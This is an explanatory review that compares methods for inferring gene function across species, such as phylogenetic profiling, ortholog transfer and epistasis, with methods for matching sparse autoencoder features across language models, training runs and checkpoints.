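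The calculation also treats the species as independent samples, but related species inherit their genes from the same ancestors. Suppose the common ancestor of all eight had every gene, each branch of the tree has a 10% chance of losing any given gene, and lost genes never return. V's pattern requires only one loss, in the ancestor of species 5 to 8, and no loss on the seven branches within the other group. The probability that an unrelated gene has the same history is 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or about 5%. U's pattern requires four separate losses and no loss on the ten other branches, so the probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1 in 29,000. Among 20,000 unrelated genes, roughly 1,000 would match V, and probably none or one would match U. The match between U and K is therefore good evidence of a connection, while the match between V and L is almost no evidence of one.

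Modelling every loss on a tree takes a lot of computing. In *An improved method for identifying functionally linked proteins using phylogenetic profiles*, Cokus, Mizutani and Pellegrini (2007) proposed a shortcut that places related genomes next to each other and counts the separate runs of matches, because several scattered runs are better evidence of a functional link than one long block.

M is present exactly where K is absent, which may mean that M performs K's function in the species that lack K. Peer Bork and co-workers used such opposite patterns to find unrelated enzymes that perform the same step in making thiamine (vitamin B₁). This is convergence, so a search for similar sequences would have missed the match.

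Profiling has worked better in bacteria than in animals. *Towards validating the hypothesis of phylogenetic profiling* (Loganantharaj and Atwi, 2007) grouped human and mouse genes by their profiles, and the genes in a group often had little in common. One cause may be large gene families. Ranea, Yeats and colleagues (2007) point out in *Predicting Protein Function with Hierarchical Phylogenetic Profiles* that in organisms with a cell nucleus, many families have members in nearly every species, so their profiles contain little information. Members of such a family are also easy to mistake for one another.

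### The mitochondrial calcium uniporter

Profiling helped end a roughly fifty-year search for the genes that encode the uniporter, the channel through which mitochondria take up calcium. Physiologists had already measured the channel's behaviour in detail.

The mitochondria of vertebrates and trypanosomes (single-celled parasites) take up calcium through a channel called the uniporter, but those of baker's yeast don't. In 2010, Fabiana Perocchi, Vamsi Mootha and colleagues looked for mitochondrial proteins present in the same species as this uptake and absent from yeast. They silenced 13 of the best candidates one at a time and found one whose loss stopped calcium uptake, which they named MICU1. It binds calcium but isn't built like a channel, so it seemed to regulate the uniporter.

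The next step was to find MICU1's partners. Biologists would normally pull the protein out of cells and see what comes with it, but this was technically prohibitive for MICU1, according to Harvard Medical School. Baughman, Perocchi and colleagues (2011), in *Integrative genomics identifies MCU as an essential component*, searched existing data in three ways:

- They compared MICU1's profile across 500 species with the profiles of about 20,000 mammalian genes.
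- They looked for genes whose activity rises and falls with MICU1's across 81 mouse tissues and cell types.
- They compared the amounts of about 1,100 mitochondrial proteins across 14 mouse tissues.

One unstudied protein, which the team named MCU, tied for eighth place in the first search, came second in the next and first in the last. Its sequence does not resemble MICU1's, yet 495 of the 500 species had either both genes or neither. That count doesn't show how many separate losses produced the pattern. Many species without a uniporter have also lost most other mitochondrial functions, so other mitochondrial genes could have similar profiles. The agreement between different kinds of data was probably more informative than the profile alone.

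The team then tested the prediction by silencing MCU. In human cells, the less MCU messenger RNA remained, the less calcium the mitochondria took up. Adding a copy of MCU that had been made resistant to the silencing RNA restored uptake, so the loss was not caused by the RNA acting on some other gene. The team also silenced MCU in the livers of living mice, where its messenger RNA fell by 84%. Mitochondria from these livers took up almost no calcium but otherwise worked normally.

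De Stefani, Raffaello and colleagues (2011), in *A forty-kilodalton protein of the inner membrane is the mitochondrial calcium uniporter*, independently found the same protein, MCU, also partly by looking at which species have it. They put purified MCU into an artificial membrane and detected currents like the uniporter's. But which protein forms the pore was still unclear, because silencing any of the candidate genes reduced calcium uptake. Chaudhuri, Sancak and colleagues (2013), in *MCU encodes the pore conducting mitochondrial calcium currents*, settled the question by directly measuring currents across the mitochondrial membrane.

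Researchers also had to revise MICU1's role. They first thought it helped open the channel, but later work found it is crucial for keeping the channel closed when there is little calcium outside, according to *Recent advances in the molecular mechanism of mitochondrial calcium uptake*. Comparison across species had shown that MICU1 and MCU work together, but not what each one does.

Most fungi did not fit the pattern, because they have a gene that resembles MCU but no MICU1, and the mitochondria of the species tested don't take up calcium through a uniporter. In *Discovery of EMRE in fungi resolves the true evolutionary history*, Pittis, Goh and colleagues (2020) explained this with a tree based on 1,156 genomes. The gene had duplicated in the common ancestor of animals and fungi. Animals kept one copy and most fungi kept the other, so the fungal gene is a paralog of MCU. Biologists had long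 mistaken it for the ortholog, and several groups had determined the structure of the fungal protein to learn how the uniporter works.

Only three of the fungi studied had kept the animal-like copy. They were also the only ones with MICU1 and with EMRE, another protein the animal channel needs. Pittis and colleagues put genes from two of these fungi into baker's yeast. The animal-like MCU, together with EMRE from the same fungus, made the yeast's mitochondria take up calcium, while the fungal paralog did not.

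### Whether orthologs really keep their function better

Biologists prefer to copy functions between orthologs because they expect duplicated genes to change more freely, since one copy can do the old job while the other takes on a new one. Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011) tested this expectation in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, using the experimentally established functions of more than 8,900 human and mouse genes. They scored the functional similarity of 2,579 pairs of orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs from 0 to 1.

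For biological processes, orthologs scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on average, whether their sequences were 51% or 99% identical. Paralogs scored significantly higher than orthologs when their sequences were at least 70% identical, and paralogs within one species scored highest. Nehrt and colleagues concluded that a protein's function depends more on the cell it works in than on its sequence.

Critics blamed incomplete database records. In one of Nehrt and colleagues' examples, the sequences of a human gene and its mouse ortholog were 94% identical, but their functional similarity score was only 5%. Databases described the human gene with 45 terms and the mouse gene with 13. *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*, a 2012 reply, argues that studies of people and mice tend to discover different parts of the same function. If human studies record a gene's role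 in immunity and mouse studies record its role in development, the score will be low even if the gene has both roles in both species.

Two genes can also appear more similar in function because the same researchers studied both. Nehrt and colleagues found that pairs scored 0.1 to 0.3 higher if the same paper had described both genes. The trend remained when they repeated the analysis using only separate papers, but separate papers can still come from the same laboratory. Altenhoff, Studer and colleagues (2012), in *Resolving the Ortholog Conjecture*, corrected for shared authorship and several other biases in data from 13 genomes. After these corrections, orthologs were slightly but significantly more similar than paralogs.

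Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubt that such records can settle the matter. They instead used measurements of gene activity, which don't depend on what biologists chose to study, and found support for the usual view. *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs* (2016) also supports it. But the tissues in which a gene is active are only part of its function. Orthologs seem to be the better guide on average, but their advantage in recorded function is small, and a recent duplicate may well be more informative than a distant ortholog.

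### How wrong annotations spread

Errors accumulate when biologists copy a function from a gene whose own function was copied from another gene. If each transfer were right 90% of the time, 59% of genes would be assigned the right function after five successive transfers. Correcting the first entry doesn't correct the entries copied from it.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often proteins were assigned the wrong function in 37 well-studied families of enzymes. They checked whether each protein had the sequence patterns and the specific amino acids needed for its annotated reaction. Swiss-Prot, which experts curate by hand, had almost no errors for most families. In three databases that rely largely on automatic annotation, the average error rate ranged from about 5% to 63%, depending on the group of enzymes. In one of these databases,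 almost none of the entries from 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those from 2005.

About 85% of the errors in that database were overpredictions, in which the annotation was more specific than the evidence allowed. An annotation might, for example, give an exact reaction for a protein that only resembled the wider group. When Schnoes and colleagues later checked 111 of the wrong entries, databases had fixed only three.

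*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) measured the activity of 122 proteins from a single enzyme class in the laboratory and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class may be wrongly annotated. Neither study's figures apply to genes in general, because both studies looked at enzymes. Schnoes and colleagues also chose groups in which similar proteins catalyse different reactions, so copying annotations between them is especially likely to cause errors.

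### What comparison takes for granted

Biologists must first establish which genes correspond across species, and often there is no single match. In vertebrates, MCU duplicated, and the second copy, MCUb, reduces the channel's activity. A fly's MCU is equally related to human MCU and MCUb, so ancestry alone can't show which of them does the same job. Trypanosomes also have a protein called MCUb that attaches to their MCU, but it comes from a separate duplication and can't replace human MCUb.

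The genes must also share an origin. Common descent lets a biologist infer unseen similarities from visible ones, because a gene passes down as a whole. If two proteins match at hundreds of positions, they probably inherited the rest of their structure from the same ancestor too. Similarities from convergent evolution don't support this inference. For example, bat and butterfly wings are both broad and flat because flight requires it, but butterfly wings don't contain the bones found in bat wings.

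Finally, the genes must have kept the same function since they separated. Even then, orthologs may not be interchangeable. When Pittis and colleagues tested proteins from two fungi in baker's yeast, human MCU worked with either fungus's EMRE, but neither fungus's MCU worked with human EMRE.

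## Comparing features across training runs, models and checkpoints

Biologists can match genes between species because each gene is a long sequence that changes slowly over generations. Features have no such sequence, but researchers can compare their directions, their activations on each input and, if a later layer uses them, their effects on the output. Two features can match in one of these respects and differ in another, so researchers have to decide what "the same feature" means before comparing models.

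### Direction, activation and effect

Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity measure for each respect. Take feature $j$ from one dictionary and feature $k$ from another, both trained on the same layer of the same model. The similarity of their directions is

$$s_{\text{dir}}(j,k) = d_j \cdot d_k$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity of their activations is

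$$s_{\text{act}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the two activations always keep the same proportion, and 0 if the features are never active together. For the effect, let $e_j(x) = F(x - f_j(x)\,d_j) - F(x)$ be the change in the output $F$ when a researcher ablates feature $j$. Then

$$s_{\text{eff}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

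Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two small constructions that direction and activation can disagree completely:

- **Same direction, separate activations.** Suppose the layer's activation vector always points in direction $g$, and only its length $z$ varies. One feature is active when $z$ is at most 2, and another when $z$ is larger. Both have direction $g$, so $s_{\text{dir}} = 1$, but they are never active together, so $s_{\text{act}} = 0$.
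- **Same activations, perpendicular directions.** Suppose the vector is always $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature has direction $g_1$, another has direction $g_2$, and both have activation $z$ on every input. Now $s_{\text{act}} = 1$ and $s_{\text{dir}} = 0$.

In both constructions the two features together rebuild the activations exactly, so bad training isn't to blame for the disagreement.

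Two features can have different effects even when their directions are nearly the same. For example, in a layer of two neurons, the directions (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.96/1.04, or about 0.92. If later layers take input only from the second neuron, ablating the first feature lowers that input and ablating the second raises it.

Directions are the easiest of the three to compare because the comparison requires no text. But it works only within one model, since the neurons of two models don't correspond and their layers may differ in size. To compare features across models, researchers must either compare activations on the same texts or first learn a map from one model's activations to the other's.

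### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

The simplest comparison involves one model. If researchers train two SAEs on the same layer, any difference between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs, not the network, as when two programs annotate the same genome differently.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. All 96 saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights. The team counted two features as a match if the similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. The reappearance rate of feature $i$ is the share of the $N$ other SAEs that contain a match:

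$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \; d_i \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\Big]$$

Suppose there are only four other SAEs, and the most similar directions in them score 0.91, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.88. Three of the four reach 0.7, so the rate is 75%. The real experiment used $N = 95$ other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 95%, which means at least 91 matches, and unstable if its rate is at most 5%, which means at most four. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable, and the average rate was about 75%.

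Chance doesn't explain these matches, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The threshold of 0.7 is still loose, since directions with that similarity are 46 degrees apart. Even a similarity of 0.92 doesn't guarantee a similar effect, as the two-neuron example shows.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had reported much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They found that SAEs with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The nearest equivalent in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment is the average rate of 75%, which is also the average share of one SAE's features with a match in another.

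The matching rule probably doesn't explain the gap. Paulo and Belrose paired features one to one, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same counterpart, but the two rules gave almost identical results on the GPT-2 dictionaries. The model, layer and type of SAE matter more. Across three models, three layers of each and three dictionary sizes, between 32% and 68% of features were stable and between 0.5% and 47% were unstable, so no single percentage describes SAEs in general. On GPT-2, 81% of features were stable in SAEs that penalise total activity, but these SAEs explained only 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main SAEs. Longer training helped only up to a point, since about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

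### What the unstable features do

| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which an average feature is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Example of a label | The phrase "no longer" | The substring "wr" at the start of words |

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling, while stable ones are more likely to respond to phrases, grammar or meaning. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

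To compare the effects of stable and unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each from the reconstruction and passed the result to the rest of GPT-2. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and made GPT-2's predictions only slightly worse. Removing the stable ones did much more damage. The four-to-one ratio more than compensates for the difference in frequency, so rarity alone doesn't explain why the unstable features had less effect. But the result is an average over ordinary text, and an unstable feature could still matter on the few inputs that activate it.

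Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 and two other small models. They ranked features by average squared activation and measured how much each group contributed to the mismatch between dictionaries. The strongest features, which made up half of the total squared activation, contributed 16 to 29% of the mismatch, while the weakest, which made up a tenth, contributed 28 to 40%.

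Their method also measures partial matches, which a yes-or-no threshold hides. It divides each feature's activity among its counterparts to keep the overall mismatch low. In one pair of SAEs, the method assigned 99% of the activity of a feature active on "mom", "dad" and "my" to a single counterpart, but this covered only 55% of the counterpart's own activity. The counterpart corresponds to more than one feature, much as one fly gene can correspond to two human genes.

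An unstable feature can still reflect real structure in the activations, because several dictionaries can describe the same part of the activation space equally well with different directions. For example, one SAE might place three features in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, while another places three in the same plane at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can build any vector in the plane from positive amounts of its features. Yet every feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none of them match even though both SAEs recover the same plane.

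Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one SAE spanned much the same subspace as those of another. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features filled 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally many stable ones. Even 59% is about 450 dimensions, far more than the two of the plane in the artificial data, so the shared subspace is weak evidence about which concepts it contains. The team also acknowledges that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

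The practical advice for functional annotation is to train several SAEs and label the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the most reproducible features of several runs. After brief training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

### One dictionary for four models

Comparing different models is harder because their activations have different sizes and their tokenizers split text differently. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid matching separate dictionaries by training one dictionary on four models at once. The models are base versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with roughly a billion parameters.

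Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same numbered list of features. A program first aligns the token sequences so that every model has processed the same span of text. The four encoders then compute feature activations, which the program scales to equal size and adds up for each feature. The 128 features with the highest totals become active in all four models, but each model keeps its own activation strengths. In half of the training steps, the program instead selects the features using one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations from that model's features, and also from every other model's features.

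When each model selected its features independently, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations on average. Separate SAEs explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much. For a given token, the four models had an average of 59 of their 128 selected features in common.

A label that is right for a feature in one of the four models may also be right in the other three. Ognev and colleagues tested this with four scores, where higher is better. They kept a label if its clarity was at least 0.9 in one or more models, then scored it on all four models.

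| | What it rates | One label from pooled examples | Clearest of four model-specific labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with a label that passed | – | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| Clarity | Whether text written to fit the label activates the feature | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Responsiveness | Whether natural text that fits the label activates it | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Purity | Whether other text leaves it inactive | 0.40 | 0.42 |
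| Faithfulness | Whether steering with it produces what the label describes | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Labels transfer fairly well. Pooled labels passed in 10.6% of all combinations of feature and model, so a label that passed in at least one of the four models passed in about 2.5 of them on average (4 × 10.6 / 17.2). However, only 17 to 30% of features have a label worth transferring. This low percentage is mainly due to labelling rather than sharing, because only 4 to 10% of features in separate SAEs had a label that passed.

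The features' effects agreed less between models than their triggers did. The clarity of a feature's pooled label correlated at 0.93 between models, but its faithfulness correlated at only 0.37. Ognev and colleagues also computed Arad and colleagues' output score, which measures how strongly a feature promotes its own top tokens, and found a correlation of 0.48. They conclude that the features' functions only partly match.

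Some of the agreement comes from training, which rewards the models for picking the same features at related strengths. Training doesn't reward them for sharing labels, so the label scores are better evidence that the models have something in common.

The team also froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only a new encoder and decoder for each. For Hunyuan 1.8B, which comes from an unrelated company, the frozen dictionary explained 101% as much variance as the model's own separate SAE. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the old labels are right for the new model. The detailed check of meaning covered only six features, which were active on the same kinds of text in the attached models as in the original four. Anyone who reuses the whole list of labels also copies its mistakes, as biologists do when they copy annotations between genes.

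### Stitching models together

A more direct test is to translate one model's activations into another's and see whether the second model can use them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. For each pair, they trained one map in each direction, which multiplies an activation vector by a matrix and adds an offset. One model processes the text up to a chosen layer, the map translates its activations, and the other model finishes the prediction. The table gives the prediction loss, where lower is better.

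| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which is true mainly of GPT-2. There, the small model followed by the large one does as well as the small one alone. With Gemma, the same arrangement raises the large model's loss by 0.92, so the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 60%.

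Because the map is linear apart from the offset, it also translates features. If $P$ is the matrix from the small model to the large one, a feature with direction $d$ in the small model gets the direction $dP$ in the large one. An SAE translated this way works worse than one trained on the large model, partly because its directions can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. It is more useful as a starting point for training, and in the Pythia pair it cut the computation needed to train a good SAE by 30 to 50%. Directions for steering a model into another language transferred almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others.

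Researchers can also connect models from different families, though perhaps not every pair. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common activation space for five models and reused one SAE across them. They first screened candidates by fitting a linear map from each model's activations to those of Llama 3.2 3B and measuring how often a translated activation was closest to Llama's activation for the same text, out of 4,096 texts. The models they kept all scored at least 90%, and the rest scored 5% or less. A rejected model might still have many of the same features, since a single linear map is a strict requirement. But success with five models that passed this screen is weak evidence about language models in general.

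### Convergence without descent

Two separately trained models have no common ancestor, so similar features in them are more like bat and butterfly wings, which evolved independently, than like orthologous genes. The features are probably similar because the models have similar training text, similar architectures and the same task of predicting the next token. For example, if "no longer" appears often in the training text, detecting it helps a model predict the next token, whatever its initial weights.

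This limits what a match can show. Convergence, unlike descent, is evidence of further similarities only in properties that the shared conditions favour. Similar text favours similar triggers in all models, but each model's later layers learned to use that model's own features, and these uses may differ between models. This fits Ognev and colleagues' finding that triggers agreed across models more closely than effects did. A researcher who finds a familiar feature in a new model can therefore reuse its trigger label as a good first guess, but should measure its effect again.

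If several models develop the same feature independently, it probably helps with the task. Finding the feature in models descended from a common ancestor is weaker evidence, because they can inherit a useless feature. But even separately trained models can share features that reflect accidental patterns in the data if they were trained on much the same web pages.

### Crosscoders and fine-tuned models

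A fine-tuned model descends from its base, since training starts from a copy of the base model's weights and changes them. Each component, down to the individual neuron, has a definite counterpart in the base model. Researchers can therefore compare directions in the two models without first learning a map between them.

To see which features fine-tuning changed, researchers often use a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for several models or checkpoints. Each feature has a single activation on a given input but a separate direction for every model $c$. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the loss as

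$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i^{\,c} \rVert$$

The directions can have any length here, and a feature that one model lacks should have a direction of length zero in that model. For a base model and its fine-tuned version, the relative length is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

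An $r$ near 0 means only the base model has the feature, near 1 means only the fine-tuned model has it, and near 0.5 means both do. For example, lengths of 0.9 in the base model and 0.3 in the fine-tuned model give an $r$ of 0.25.

The penalty on length can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature has activation 1, its true length is 2 in the tuned model and 0.3 in the base, and the penalty has a weight of 0.8. Keeping the base direction at its true length adds 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the loss through the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.3² = 0.09 through reconstruction error. Training will therefore drop it, and $r$ will be 1, although fine-tuning only strengthened a feature that the base model already had.

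The choice of text can also hide differences. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the base version of Gemma 2 with its instruction-tuned version. Its developers put conversations in a plain format because Gemma's official chat format often breaks the base model. But they suspect that some features specific to the chat model are most active on the special markers in the official format, so the comparison could miss features it should find.

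Ognev and colleagues' dictionary provides a small test of whether descent matters. They attached the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was among the original four models, and it reached 101% of the variance explained by its own SAE. Hunyuan, which has no ancestor among the four, did equally well. Descent gave no visible advantage on this measure, perhaps because training the new encoder and decoder made up for the differences between models.

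### Matching features to abilities

Biologists found the channel MCU partly by looking for proteins that occur in the same species as a known activity. Researchers could do something similar with networks by recording which models have an ability and looking for features that occur in the same models. No study seems to have done this across many separately trained models yet, but several have compared features with abilities in other ways.

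Bayazit and colleagues came closest by comparing checkpoints from single training runs. An early checkpoint is a direct ancestor of a later one, so they compared features within one line of descent. Pythia 1B learned to make verbs agree with their subjects early in training. Its accuracy rose from near 50%, the level of guessing, after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. The team trained a crosscoder on the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and estimated how much ablating each feature would harm agreement at each checkpoint. They then divided each of a feature's three effects by their sum to see when the feature mattered. A feature for the noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the three successive checkpoints, while one for prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

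Accuracy hardly changed between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many of the most important features mattered almost exclusively at one of the two. A model can therefore keep an ability while replacing the features behind it. A search for features that appear whenever the ability does would miss these features, just as phylogenetic profiling misses an enzyme if some species use an unrelated one for the same step.

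Other studies cover parts of the problem:

- Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also tracked features with crosscoders and connected their development to performance. Most features began to form around one point in training, and more complex ones appeared later.
- Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, compared model sizes as well as checkpoints and found thresholds of both training time and size at which features appear.
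- *Qwen-Scope* (2026) treats the features that a benchmark's questions activate as a fingerprint of the abilities it tests. This connects features to abilities by their activity within a model, which doesn't show that the model needs them.

Checkpoints from one run, like closely related species, are a poor basis for profiling because too many features share the same pattern of presence and absence. If researchers compare ten checkpoints, an ability that appears once and then stays has nine possible starting points. If the 16,384 features of a dictionary also stayed once they appeared, and were spread evenly over those points, about 1,800 would match the ability by chance. If most features form around one point, as Ge and colleagues found, an ability that appeared there would match most of the dictionary.

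Separately trained models would be much more informative. Suppose five of ten independent models have the ability, and each feature is present in five of the ten at random. The chance that a given feature matches the ability perfectly is then 1 in 252, so about 65 of 16,384 features would match by chance. With twenty models, split in half the same way, the chance is 1 in 184,756, and probably no features would match by chance. Fine-tuned versions of one base model would together count as roughly one model. The models would also need to differ in specific abilities and not just in size, since larger models tend to have more features and more abilities. Researchers could do this by training models of the same size with different kinds of text left out.

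Researchers would also need a reliable way to tell whether a model has a feature. A feature with a reappearance rate of 75% is missing from a quarter of the SAE dictionaries trained on the same model. If ten models all had the feature, one SAE per model would find it in all ten only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). With three SAEs per model, this rises to about 85%, if each SAE finds or misses the feature independently.

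Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, faced the same difficulty when they followed features through the training of an image model. Applying one checkpoint's SAE to another checkpoint could miss a feature whose direction had changed, while training a new SAE for each checkpoint could miss a feature that the new SAE had failed to learn. They therefore used both methods and took the higher of the two similarities. Some features also moved to a different layer early in training, so a feature can seem to have disappeared if only one layer is checked.

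Small differences between models or checkpoints have to be compared with noise. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures this noise for single neurons in OpenCoder 1.5B, a model for programming. For each element of the Python language, such as the *for* loop, a program generates two sets of prompts with different surrounding code. Each set yields a profile of how strongly every neuron responds, and the distance between the two profiles is the noise. For profiles with similarity $s$, this distance is $\sqrt{2(1-s)}$. If the two sets give profiles with a similarity of 0.98, the noise is 0.2. Two checkpoints with a similarity of 0.92 are 0.4 apart, or twice the noise. If neighbouring checkpoints differ by less than the noise, researchers can't say that a change happened between them. Wilam also runs the same prompts through a copy of the model with random weights to see how much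 of a profile appears without training.

A function inferred from a matching profile would still be only a prediction. Baughman and colleagues tested their prediction by silencing MCU. Researchers could likewise ablate the matched feature in several of the models that have it and check whether each model loses the matched ability but keeps its other abilities.

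## Working out what a whole circuit does

Knowing what triggers a component and what it affects doesn't show how it works with other components. Replogle and colleagues, for example, placed the protein C7orf26 in a complex but could not say what its part of the complex does. To understand a whole process, biologists ask which genes work together and in what order they act. Interpretability researchers ask the same questions about features.

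### Guilt by association

Biologists often infer that a gene takes part in the same process as genes that are active alongside it or whose proteins bind to its own. They call this guilt by association. Baughman and colleagues used it in their search for the calcium channel MCU by looking for genes whose activity rises and falls with that of *MICU1*.

To apply the idea to every gene at once, researchers build a network whose links represent binding or shared activity. In the simplest method, neighbour voting, a gene's score for a function is the share of its neighbours known to have that function. If three of a gene's five neighbours repair DNA, it scores 0.6 for DNA repair. Researchers test the method by hiding some known functions and checking whether it recovers them. In *Systematic survey reveals general applicability of "guilt-by-association" within gene coexpression networks* (2005),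 Wolfe, Kohane and Butte concluded that the principle applies broadly.

*The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2011) showed that much of this success comes from how many links a gene has rather than which genes it is linked to. Genes with many links also tend to have many recorded functions, so a method can do well by assigning every function to the best-connected genes. The cancer gene P53, for example, has so many known roles that guessing "P53" for any process is right surprisingly often.

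They measured this as the chance of ranking a random gene with the function above a random gene without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On a network of protein interactions, the prediction program GeneMANIA scored 0.70. A single list of genes, sorted by number of links and used unchanged for every function, scored 0.63. The list therefore achieved 0.13 of the program's 0.20 advantage over guessing, without any information about which genes are linked to which.

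Gillis and Pavlidis (2012), in *"Guilt by Association" Is the Exception Rather Than the Rule in Gene Networks*, then removed each of 72,481 links in a yeast network, one at a time, and found that the most important link for a function provided 39% of the performance on average. They also built an artificial mouse network of 23 links that predicted functions as well as a real one with 4.5 million. This shows that a network can pass the usual test while containing no information about most genes. It doesn't prove that the other links are worthless, because they picked those 23 links to connect genes that share many recorded functions.

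Researchers have since adopted a control for this problem. *State of the interactomes*, an evaluation of gene networks, compares neighbour voting with a ranking by number of links alone. But neighbour voting still can't help with a gene whose neighbours all have unknown functions. In the worm *C. elegans*, 72% of the protein-coding genes in a category for poorly characterised genes had no Gene Ontology term (Higgins, Weisman and colleagues, 2022, *Defining characteristics and conservation of poorly annotated genes in Caenorhabditis elegans*).

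None of this counts against using association to pick a candidate for an experiment, as Baughman and colleagues did with MCU.

### Ordering genes with double mutants

Association doesn't show which gene acts first. Geneticists can often find out through epistasis analysis, in which they check which of two single mutants the double mutant resembles. They use the arithmetic of double knockouts for a different purpose, to test whether losing both genes does more damage than expected.

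A well-known example comes from *C. elegans*, in which 131 cells normally die as the worm develops. Without the gene *ced-3*, these cells survive. Without *ced-9*, many cells that should live die instead. Two arrangements would explain this:

- *ced-9* blocks *ced-3*, and *ced-3* kills the cell.
- *ced-3* blocks *ced-9*, and *ced-9* protects the cell from something else that would kill it.

Both arrangements predict the same results for single mutants, but different results for a worm that lacks both genes. The worm's cells should live if *ced-3* does the killing, and die if *ced-9* acts last, protecting cells from death. In 1992, Michael Hengartner, Ronald Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that the cells live.

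| Missing gene | Cells that should live | Cells that should die |
|---|---|---|
| None | Live | Die |
| *ced-3* | Live | Live |
| *ced-9* | Die | Die |
| Both | Live | Live |

The double mutant looks like the *ced-3* mutant, so *ced-3* acts after *ced-9*, but *ced-9* may not act on *ced-3* directly. Biologists later found that the *ced-9* protein inhibits the protein of a third gene, *ced-4*, which would otherwise activate the *ced-3* protein.

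The table also shows why geneticists need to look at the right cells. Loss of *ced-9* makes no difference in cells that were going to die anyway. *From Classical Genetics to Quantitative Genetics to Systems Biology* explains more generally that a mutation's effect is visible only when the signal controlling the pathway is in a particular state.

The logic can fail in several ways. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* explains that Leon Avery and Steven Wasserman, who worked out the rules, assumed that the signal and both genes are either on or off. If a *ced-3* mutation left the gene partly working, losing *ced-9* as well might still kill some cells, making the result hard to interpret. If the two single mutants look alike, the double mutant can't resemble one more than the other. If the genes act in parallel, the double mutant may look like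 neither single mutant.

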